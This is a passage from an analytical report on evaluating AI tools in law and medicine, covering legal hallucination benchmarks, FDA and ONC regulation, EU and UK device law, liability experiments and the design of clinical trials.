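Court cases have also involved AI products made for lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The appeal court said that the risk of error persists "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Demir reports that six months later another federal court dealt with filings whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases show that such errors happen, but measuring how often requires putting questions to the products and marking the answers.

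### The Stanford test of legal products

Stanford researchers did this first, in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, preprint 2024, journal publication 2025). They put roughly 200 preset questions to the products. Some were ordinary research questions, and others depended on a particular state or date or contained a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. This definition covers much more than invented cases, and it suits lawyers' needs better.

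By this definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to draw on, hallucinated on 43%. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, also hallucinated on 17%, partly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. Providers had marketed some of these tools as free of hallucinations. Lawyers and librarians still quote the range of 17% to 33%, as in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*.

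For the first version of the study, the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's tool, because Thomson Reuters had not given them access to Westlaw's. The company objected that Ask Practical Law AI was the wrong product for general research. It then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which did worse. Thomson Reuters replied that in its own tests the tool was about 90% accurate on the kinds of questions its customers ask. LexisNexis said that it had promised real citations, not perfect answers.

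The Thomson Reuters objection has some force, because a set of questions that includes traps will produce more errors than a normal week's work. LexisNexis concedes more than it defends in its reply. If the company guarantees only that a linked case exists, the lawyer still has to check whether the case supports the answer, which takes most of the time. Both products have also changed since 2024, so the rates do not describe what a lawyer would get today.

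### Newer tests, and who stayed away

The best-known comparison since then is *VLAIR* (October 2025), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered 200 research questions, most of which large American law firms had helped to write. Practising lawyers answered the same questions within two weeks, using any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

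The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the legal products. The legal products scored about six points higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. Markers could give partial credit, so a score of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have lost marks for leaving out details that were in the model answer but that a client wouldn't have needed.

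One set of figures in the report needs care. Vals AI says that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by 31 points on average where they won, and that the lawyers' average margin was 9 points where they won. Those margins would give the AI products an overall lead of

(150 × 31 − 50 × 9) ÷ 200 = 21 points

but the reported lead is between 5 and 9. The margins must have been worked out on some other basis, and the overall scores are the safer guide.

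The biggest sellers of legal research are missing from these results. Legal Tech Monitor (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and that vLex agreed to take part but then withdrew, saying the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Lexis+ AI had also withdrawn from the tasks in an earlier Vals AI study, the *Vals Legal AI Report*, which tested other kinds of legal work. Vals AI lets any company withdraw before publication, and it has a commercial relationship with at least one of the participants. Withdrawing doesn't prove that a product did badly, but when companies can see how a test is going and leave, the published scores will tend to make the remaining products look better than they are. The scores also don't cover the products that most lawyers already have.

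Researchers with a subscription can still test those products. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis advertise for comparing the laws of all fifty states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and checked the answers against a survey that government lawyers take more than six months to compile. They also tested STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped build.

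| | Westlaw AI | Lexis+ AI | STARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 58% | 64% | 83% |
| Laws in the official survey that the tool found | 91% | 29% | 87% |
| "Yes" answers that matched the survey | 50% | 69% | 76% |

Neither commercial tool did much better than answering "yes" to every question, which would have been right half the time. Westlaw AI found nearly all the laws but also reported hundreds that were not in the survey, for example by treating a statute on child support as one on food stamps. Lexis+ AI missed seven laws in ten. A lawyer could catch most of Westlaw AI's false reports by looking up everything it cited, though this would take a lot of time. Checking Lexis+ AI's citations would not reveal the laws it missed.

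The comparison favours STARA somewhat. The Westlaw tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background to each question. They also rechecked 181 answers in which STARA seemed to have reported a law that did not exist. In 135 of them, STARA was right and the government lawyers had missed the law, which raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers did not fully recheck the commercial tools' answers in the same way, but when they checked 47 such answers from Westlaw AI, across three questions, only 5 were right. The 135 missed laws show that human research also has gaps, even after six months' work by specialists.

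Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed, and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. A firm that tested the tool one way and used it another would not have measured the accuracy its lawyers were getting.

Thomson Reuters has since built its own benchmark. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), by a company vice-president, describes how experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks. It is reasonable to use complex tasks, since real research seldom comes as a single question. But the company chose the tasks and published the results, so it was evaluating its own product, as Epic did with its sepsis model.

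### When the right case is missing

Most of these tests measure whether a tool can find the right authority. Demir tested what language models do when the right one is missing. He used 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each with a gap where the judge had summarized an earlier case. The model had to choose the right summary from five or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 passages, he replaced the right summary with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the correct answer.

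Six general language models chose a wrong summary in 38% to 86% of those passages. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had picked the right summary 88% of the time when it was always on the list. Demir also asked one model, GPT-6 Luna, how confident it was in a sample of its answers, and its confidence in the wrong ones averaged 91%. Most of the six models were cheap, and he ran them with little time to reason and no database to search, so a good legal product may do better. Still, lawyers often look for support that doesn't exist, as Schwartz did.

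Demir cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which newer models did not consistently invent fewer citations. GPT-5.1, for example, invented more than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. His own results suggest a partial remedy. He tested a different type of model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It wrongly chose an option in as few as 30% of the passages without a right answer, but it also rejected about a quarter of the passages that had one. When he accepted an answer only if both types of model gave it, the number of wrong citations halved.

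### A trial with law students

None of these tests had lawyers use the tools. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) came closer, with a randomized trial of 127 law students from two American universities. The students did six tasks, including analysing a complaint and drafting a persuasive letter. For each task, they worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, vLex's retrieval-augmented tool.

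Both o1-preview and Vincent AI improved the quality of students' legal work. They also raised productivity, which combines quality and speed, on five of the six tasks. The statistically significant productivity gains ranged from 34% to 140%. In an earlier trial, students using GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. Students who used o1-preview made deeper arguments but handed in some invented sources or facts, while those who used Vincent AI handed in about as many as students who worked without AI.

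This trial is the best evidence that AI can help with legal work, and it supports retrieval-augmented tools in particular. But its participants were students, so it doesn't settle how practising lawyers would do. An experienced lawyer has less to gain from a tool that organizes an argument, and may spot a strange citation sooner or be too busy to notice it. Invented material was also rare in the trial, so the comparison between the tools rests on few cases. The Vals study did include lawyers, but they worked without AI. Neither study measured what share of a tool's errors practising lawyers miss, which matters most for reliance.

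### The errors an opponent won't find

Opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations, and Avianca's lawyers told the judge about Schwartz's invented cases within two weeks. Doctors lack this safeguard because they have no opponent with a reason to check their choice of dose. But the safeguard works best against invented cases, which are quick to look up.

A real case that does not support the argument is harder to catch than an invented one. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases the simplest failure, and argues that a citation is reliable only if the authority supports the claim in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at that stage of the case. Checking this can take hours. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries were harder to detect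 than false citations. One had asked the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants legal questions and read the cases they cited. He found that the answers sounded reasonable, but the cases often did not say what the assistant claimed. Opposing lawyers with large budgets may also read the cited cases, but those with forty other clients may not have time.

The adversarial process is least likely to catch an AI tool's mistake when the mistake is an omission. If the tool fails to find a decision that would win the case, the opposing lawyer has no incentive to find it. American ethics rules generally require her to tell the court about binding authority against her own client if she knows of it, but they don't require her to search for it. The judge may find the decision, or may decide the case on what the two sides have supplied.

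Much legal work also never reaches an opponent. A worker who has received too much unemployment benefit might ask a lawyer whether she has to pay it back. Some states waive the debt if the agency made the mistake, and these waivers were the largest group of laws that the government's survey missed. If the lawyer's tool misses the waiver too, he will tell her to repay the money, and she will. Neither of them will have reason to think the advice was wrong.

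## What must be shown before a clinical AI tool may be used?

An American company can offer doctors a chatbot for treatment advice without showing any regulator that its answers are right, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software for clinicians from the medical devices that the FDA regulates.

### The boundary of device law

Software escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's client note, sets out in full. In short:

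1. It does not process a medical image, or a signal such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record, published studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, as opposed to a patient, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of the advice independently, and not to rely primarily on the advice when deciding about a patient.

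Computer-aided detection for mammograms fails the image condition, so it is a device. A chatbot that answers a doctor's typed questions from journal articles easily meets the first three conditions, so whether it is a device depends on the last, the review condition.

That condition concerns the maker's intention. The statute, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), requires that it be "not the intent" that the professional rely primarily on the recommendations. A company does not have to measure whether doctors review anything. It also judges for itself whether its product meets the conditions, and can start selling without seeking the FDA's agreement.

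### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance on how the agency interprets the four conditions. It is not binding, but developers follow it because it indicates when the agency is likely to act. The agency revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version with the current one on 29 January.

The main change is that the FDA now accepts software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer the doctor more than one option to avoid being regulated as a device. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* describes the change as enforcement discretion, meaning that the agency chooses not to enforce the rules. Cooley's looser description implies that such tools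 are no longer devices. The difference matters to developers because the FDA could start enforcing the rules again without a change in the law. The agency also relaxed its approach to some risk scores, such as a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke given test results and lifestyle.

Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the FDA was adding conditions Congress never wrote. The agency's commissioner, Martin Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the document does not specifically mention AI. They add that the FDA issued it without inviting public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. A day later, the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software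 devices, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

Much software still counts as a device. Cooley's examples include programs whose advice requires an immediate response (within 24 hours, for instance), programs that predict how a patient will respond to a treatment, and programs that nobody has verified and validated. Docnotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a critical blog post, adds programs that detect sepsis or stroke from real-time data. By that reading, a sepsis model like Epic's would be a device.

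### Do doctors review the basis of the advice?

The FDA's guidance discusses automation bias, and in 2026 the agency moved that discussion to the review condition. Cooley complains that the FDA still supports its concern with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. That is a fair criticism of the citation, but the FDA could easily find better support. In the Lahore trial and the mammography experiment, doctors followed wrong advice even though they were free to check it.

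The same experiments cast doubt on the condition itself, because it assumes that a doctor who can review the basis of an answer will be protected by doing so. Doctors often leave the sources unopened, and even the CORA doctors, who had to read the passages, resisted only about 35% of the wrong answers that seemed to have support. If doctors open the sources of one answer in five and then do as well as the CORA doctors, reviewing the sources will protect them from

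0.2 × 0.35 = 7%

of such errors. Even this is generous, since the CORA figure covers only doctors who had already found the right answer by themselves.

Citations also show only part of the basis for a chatbot's answer. The doctor can see which papers it cited, but not which ones it left out, or why it relied on a trial in younger patients instead of one in patients like hers.

The review condition still has a sensible purpose. Doctors have always looked things up, and few people would want the FDA to clear every textbook. Docnotes calls the principle sound but objects that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias is real. An outsider can check whether a product displays its sources, but it takes a study to find out how thousands of doctors use them.

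The other examples in the guidance also fit a chatbot badly, because a chatbot will answer almost anything. If a doctor asks how to adjust blood pressure treatment over the coming months, the answer falls well outside device law. But she might also ask what to give a patient whose heart rhythm has just become dangerous, which calls for immediate action, or whether a tumour will respond to a drug, which calls for a prediction about treatment. A program built only for either of these last two tasks would probably be a device. A company can say that it does not intend its general chatbot for them, but a doctor may well use it for them anyway. Device law could have covered the answer given to the doctor who looked up the heart drug, depending on how sick her patient was.

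### Clearance by resemblance

Software that counts as a medical device usually reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the device law. The developer must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA asks whether the two have the same intended use and whether any differences in technology raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. If the differences raise no such questions, the developer compares the products' performance. For example, the developer of a program that marks nodules on lung scans might run it on several hundred stored scans with known diagnoses and report how many nodules it found and how many false marks it made. For some products the developer also runs a reader study, but it seldom has to follow new patients.

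This route is quick, and it is reasonable when the older product is known to work. But showing that a new product is equivalent to an older one doesn't show that either helps patients. Computer-aided detection, for example, did not help doctors find more cancers in ordinary American practice, so a new product could match it in every respect and still not benefit patients. Products with no predecessor go through a separate review called De Novo, and the riskiest need premarket approval, for which the FDA normally expects clinical data.

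A significant change to a cleared device can require a new submission to the FDA, which used to make updates difficult. In 2022 Congress allowed developers to file a predetermined change control plan. The developer lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining on data from new patients, and states how it will test each one and what performance the new version must reach. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without another submission.

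A plan of this kind suits a sepsis model that its maker retrains every year, but it suits a chatbot less well. The supplier of the chatbot's underlying language model can replace that model with one that may differ in ways nobody listed in advance. Makers of chatbots that fall outside device law need no plan. They can change the model at any time, and the doctors who tested the old one may not notice.

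### The label in the health record

Another federal office briefly required developers to tell hospitals how their predictive tools had been tested. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems. Its parent department, HHS (2023), said certified systems supported care at more than 96% of hospitals. From January 2025, a certified system that offered predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, had to include 31 "source attributes" for each tool. These covered who had built and paid for the tool, its intended patients and known risks, the data used to build it, and how its developer had validated it and would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. With such a label, a hospital considering Epic's first sepsis model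 could have checked whether anyone had tested it on outside data.

ONC has now removed the requirement. In December 2025 it proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and cut back the one on decision support. The proposal drew more than 6,400 comments, and the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the AI label, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, dropped only 14 criteria but still cut back the one on decision support. It removes both the source attributes and the duty to manage risks from 28 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

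ONC argued that few clinicians opened the labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The claim about clinicians is plausible, but it came from developers, who bore the cost of the labels. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) replies that a doctor on a night shift was never the main reader, and that the labels were needed by the people who choose a hospital's software and those who monitor its safety.

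ONC removed a label because clinicians do not read it, but the FDA, which is in the same department, leaves advice software unregulated on the condition that clinicians can read the basis for its advice. Congress wrote that condition into the statute. But if doctors rarely open a page about how well a tool works, there is little reason to expect them to open the papers behind each of its answers.

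Referring the matter to the FDA also leaves a gap, because many decision-support tools in health records are not medical devices. The federal minimum for those tools is the nondiscrimination rule, which requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the tools they use, so a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone would pass. ONC has suggested it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, but it is unclear whether that would include new transparency duties, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

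### What hospitals check

Hospitals are now largely responsible for vetting these tools. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published guidance on using AI responsibly. It recommends that a hospital put named people in charge of AI, ask vendors how they tested a tool, check the tool for local risks and bias, monitor it once it is in use, train staff and report safety events. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation.

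Many hospitals did less than this before the guidance appeared. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 2023 survey of American hospitals, about two thirds of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked a model for bias. The survey doesn't show how good the checks were, and a hospital that had tested one model out of ten could still answer yes.

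Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and to ask for them again with every new version of a model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a rural hospital that has to take whatever its record system offers may not get an answer. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC assumed in its analysis that developers would spend what they save on innovation and not on lower prices, so hospitals can't count on those savings to cover the extra work.

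Recording what staff do with a tool's output costs less than a trial and can still be informative. In a Medicare pilot in Texas, AI approved 62% of coverage requests for treatment. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 58% of them, which raised the total approved to 84%. These were insurance decisions, not advice to doctors, but a hospital could count overruled alerts in the same way. The count would show how often clinicians and the tool disagree, but not which of them was right.

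### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law does not exempt software because a doctor can review the basis for its advice. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that gives information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least a class IIa device, the second-lowest of four risk classes. An independent body has to examine the maker's evidence before the product goes on sale. A program that only searches a library for papers is not a device, but one that uses the papers to give advice on a particular patient probably is.

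The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that require an independent examination. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and state how accurate the system is. They must also design it so that people can oversee it, and Article 14 specifically requires that those people be able to stay aware of automation bias. Legislators thus treated over-reliance partly as a design problem, which fits the evidence better than leaving it to doctors' diligence. But being aware of a bias does not remove it, and a provider might comply by adding a warning that users don't read. The EU has also postponed these duties until December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include emergency triage, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

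British device law still derives from older European directives and puts much software in the lowest class, where the maker certifies its own product. National Health Service safety standards also require both the supplier and the organization that introduces the software to identify its hazards and document how they control them. A British hospital therefore has to do some safety work that an American one may skip, but the standards do not require a trial.

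OpenEvidence left the UK and EU markets in the spring of 2026. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* relays a report of 28 April and the company's notice to users. In the notice, as quoted by Vera Health, a competitor that hopes to win OpenEvidence's users, the company blames "mounting regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems" and names the AI Act "among other rules".

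The company's reason is plausible but incomplete. In April the AI Act's duties for medical devices were more than a year away, and the EU has since delayed them further. Britain is not subject to the Act. The device regulation, however, already applied. A tool that can stay outside device law in America by citing its sources might well need an independent examination in Europe. It is unclear from the notice whether this influenced the company.

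Telehealth and Telecare Aware regrets the withdrawal because it deprives doctors of a reliable source, and its editor expects the company to comply eventually. Whether patients are worse off depends on what doctors use instead. Some will return to guidelines, but others will ask a general-purpose chatbot, whose maker can avoid medical device law by not presenting it as a medical product. Europe's strict rules could therefore push doctors towards tools not covered by medical rules, a drawback whose size nobody has measured. The company left before its evidence was assessed, so the withdrawal does not show that the tool would have passed.

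### Who pays when the advice is wrong

Where no regulator demands evidence, the threat of a lawsuit may be the main pressure on everyone involved. American courts judge a doctor by the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have done. A doctor who gives a harmful dose cannot normally defend herself by saying the software recommended it, but she is also not automatically at fault for ignoring software that turns out to have been right. Few courts have decided such cases, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors.

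In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who chose a drug dose after receiving AI advice and whose patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more leniently if she had followed the advice. When it had recommended an unusual dose, they were not similarly lenient if she had rejected it. These results would give a doctor worried about lawsuits a reason to follow the tool whenever it agrees with usual practice.

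In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked an abnormality on a scan. When the abnormality was a bleed in the brain, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged it, but only 50% if the AI had missed it too, even though the radiologist had made the same mistake. Participants read short summaries, without lawyers or a judge, so a real jury might not react so strongly.

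If real juries react this way, doctors have a reason to rely too much on AI. A radiologist who thinks a flag is false risks a lawsuit if she dismisses it. Ordering another scan carries almost no risk for her, though it worries the patient and the insurer has to pay for it. Liability can also discourage doctors from using AI at all, because a doctor who never consults a tool cannot be shown to have ignored it. If a chatbot logs its advice, each consultation creates evidence that the doctor might later have to explain.

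The experiment also suggests that a published error rate can protect a doctor who overrules a tool for good reason. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants how often the AI's flags were false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain case fell from 73% to just under half. A doctor can use this defence only if someone has measured the tool's error rate.

Suing the developer is harder in the United States, where courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product and a company can argue that the doctor made the final decision. The review condition strengthens that argument, because a developer that wants to stay outside device law must intend the doctor to judge the advice for herself. Europe is making claims against developers easier. A new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market from December 2026, although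 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, as Mondaq's *Virtual and Digital Health Digest, March 2025* (2025) reports. Under the new directive, a patient harmed by defective software can claim against its maker without proving negligence, which gives the maker a financial reason to find errors before a doctor does.

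## What testing would close the gap in medicine?

Few makers have shown that their clinical AI helps patients, even when the FDA has authorized it. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports on a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the agency had cleared by 5 December 2025. The researchers could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for three. They searched registries and publications, so they may have missed unpublished company work. Academic research has a similar gap. Handler's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) describes a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, in which nearly half used examination-style questions and only 5% used data from real patients.

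Better testing methods already exist. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) compared the development of clinical AI with that of drugs. A drug is tested in the laboratory, then in small safety trials, then in a large trial, and is monitored once it is on sale. An AI system can go through computer tests, a silent trial, a small live study and a large comparative trial, followed by monitoring. The table adapts this sequence to a chatbot that advises doctors and adds a study with planted errors. A hospital would have to set the limits in the last column itself, before seeing any results.

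| Stage | Question | Design | Measure | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local silent trial | How often is the tool wrong here? | Run it on local cases and hide the answers from the people treating the patients | Share of answers that are wrong or severely wrong, overall and by type of patient | Severe errors are below the limit, even at the top of the confidence interval |
| Planted-error study | How many errors do clinicians catch? | Written cases with and without the tool, which is wrong at a realistic rate | RAIR, RSR and overall accuracy | Clinicians decide better with the tool and make no more severe errors |
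| Randomized release | Does care improve? | Give the tool to clinicians or clinics at random, at once or in steps | Patient outcomes, or decisions known to affect them | Patients benefit, or any harm is below the limit |
| Monitoring | Does it still work? | Incident reports, random checks and a retest after each model change | Errors per 1,000 answers checked | Use continues while errors stay below the limit |

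The silent trial measures the tool's error rate, and the planted-error study measures how doctors respond to its answers. A hospital can use both results to estimate the share of wrong decisions before it exposes any patient to the tool.

### Silent trials

Great Ormond Street Hospital in London has run a silent trial of a model that predicts how long a patient will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model made predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024, which researchers later compared with the actual lengths of stay. An NHS team ran a similar test of software that finds abnormalities on chest X-rays. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the results helped the team configure the software and write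 its NHS safety documents.

A chatbot is harder to test this way because it produces nothing until somebody asks a question, and no later event shows whether its advice on treatment was right. A hospital could have doctors save their questions for a month, then run the tool on those questions and ask a panel of physicians to grade the answers. If the doctors already use the tool, the hospital can't hide the answers from them, but it can still have the panel grade a random sample.

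A useful sample need not be large. If about 5% of answers are wrong, grading 456 of them gives the error rate to within two percentage points either way:

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456

Severe errors are harder to test for because they are rarer. If the panel finds none in 456 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.66%. At that rate, a thousand doctors each asking 39.5 questions a month would receive about 260 severely wrong answers monthly. To rule this out, a hospital would have to grade thousands of answers or concentrate on the questions where a mistake is most dangerous.

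Hospitals have little guidance on how to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that researchers had paid less attention to this stage than to building models or to formal clinical studies. Methods and measures also varied greatly, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A trial should record more than accuracy. For tools that choose heart-rhythm drugs, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also recording delays, missing data and how often the model is run on patients it was not built for. At Penda, clinicians were already using the tool when staff discovered that its alerts arrived too late. A silent trial under a full load might have revealed this earlier.

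### Planting errors at a realistic rate

A silent trial can't measure reliance, because doctors don't see the tool's answers, but it records real errors that researchers can put into written cases for the next study. These should resemble the errors doctors will meet in practice more closely than invented ones would.

The rate of errors matters as well as the type. In Lahore the researchers planted errors in half of the cases. High rates like this keep a study small, because RSR counts only cases where the doctor was first right and the tool wrong. To measure an RSR of about 65% to within ten percentage points, researchers need roughly 87 such cases. Suppose doctors working alone are right in three quarters of the cases that the tool gets wrong. If the tool errs half the time, researchers need about 230 decisions to get those 87, close to the 264 in the Lahore trial. If it errs 5% of the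 time, they need about 2,300, or 40 cases each for 58 doctors. The true number is somewhat higher, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. A study of that size is expensive, but still small compared with a trial in patients.

Both ratios also require the doctor to answer before she sees the advice, and answering first may change how she responds to it. Researchers could show a second group of doctors the advice from the start and compare the final accuracy of the two groups. Adding a third group without the tool would show whether doctors are more accurate with it.

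If the results are good, a few clinicians could then use the tool on real patients under close supervision. Researchers can't plant errors at that point, but they can record when clinicians overrule the tool, whether they have good reason to, and what slows them down.

### Releasing the tool at random

In a cluster-randomized trial, researchers randomly assign the tool to clinicians or clinics. They seldom randomize individual patients, because a doctor who has read the tool's advice on one patient may remember it with the next. In the Nairobi trial, Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinical officers for this reason, but a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the control group access to the tool, which affected 45 visits. An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial.

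A staggered release gives every clinic the tool in random order, so each clinic serves as a comparison until its turn comes. This suits a hospital group that has already decided to buy the tool but can't install it everywhere at once. Because more clinics have the tool in later months, a bad flu season or a new model halfway through can distort the result. Researchers therefore have to compare clinics with and without the tool in the same month, and they need the vendor to keep the model unchanged until the release is complete.

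### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose that treatment fails for 2.0% of patients without a tool and 1.6% with it, or four fewer failures per 1,000 patients. This is close to the best estimate from Nairobi. The number of patients needed in each arm (the group with the tool or the group without it) is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.020 × 0.980 + 0.016 × 0.984] ÷ (0.020 − 0.016)² ≈ 17,300

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a tool that makes no difference would have a 5% chance of appearing to make one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

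The formula treats patients as independent, but patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, because some clinicians are better than others. The intracluster correlation measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians and not between patients of the same clinician. With 94 patients per clinician, as in Nairobi, and an assumed correlation of 0.02, the number of patients has to be multiplied by a design effect of

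1 + (94 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.86

The total for both arms is then about 99,000 patients (2 × 17,300 × 2.86) and 1,050 clinicians, roughly ten times as many of each as in the Nairobi trial.

The correlation of 0.02 may be too high. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.006. At that value, the total would fall to about 52,000.

Running the Nairobi trial for longer would not have been enough. At a correlation of 0.02 between outcomes for the same clinician's patients, those patients can't provide more information than 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 independent patients, however many there are. A trial of this design therefore needs at least 692 clinicians, or almost 200 with the lower correlation. A staggered release can use fewer clinicians because it also compares each clinician's results before and after the tool arrives, which reduces the effect of lasting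 differences between clinicians.

Effects on rarer outcomes are even harder to test. Agweyu and colleagues report simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in hospital admissions or deaths. They and their partners considered extending their trial but decided against it because of the cost and logistics. Running the AI model costs little, but the researchers phoned each patient on the third and fourteenth days. Doing that for 99,000 patients would take 198,000 calls, not counting unanswered ones.

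### Learning from fewer patients

A trial could be smaller if it measured what clinicians do instead of what happens to patients. In the earlier Penda study, clinicians made a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI, and Korom and colleagues found 13% fewer such errors with it. Detecting a fall of that size takes about 700 visits per arm before allowing for clustering, compared with 17,300 for the fall in treatment failure.

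But a better process of care does not guarantee better outcomes, and in the Nairobi trial only the records clearly improved. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, said in epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026) that "translating those gains into measurable patient benefit is much more challenging". The choice of process measure therefore matters. If earlier trials have shown that a drug saves lives, a tool that gets more of the right patients onto it very probably saves lives too, but no comparable evidence links more complete notes to survival.

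Researchers could also study patients who are more likely to do badly. If treatment fails for 10% of them and the tool again prevents a fifth of failures, a trial needs about 3,200 patients per arm, before adjusting for clustering. The result would apply to similar patients, but perhaps not to someone with a cold.

Another option is to pool trials. Ten clinic networks the size of Penda's could together supply about 1,000 clinicians, but they would have to define treatment failure in the same way and agree on the analysis beforehand. They would probably use different models, so the pooled result would be better evidence about this kind of tool than about any one product. That may be more useful, because products change quickly.

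A platform trial runs continuously under one protocol while researchers add and drop treatments, as they did with drugs for Covid-19. Several AI tools can share one control group. Three separate trials of three tools need six groups of patients, but a platform needs four, which means a third fewer patients. Researchers can also replace an old model with its successor without starting a new trial. The control group will be hard to maintain, because fewer and fewer doctors will agree to work without AI. Eventually a platform might only be able to show whether new models are better than old ones, and not whether either is better than no AI.

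### Monitoring and retesting

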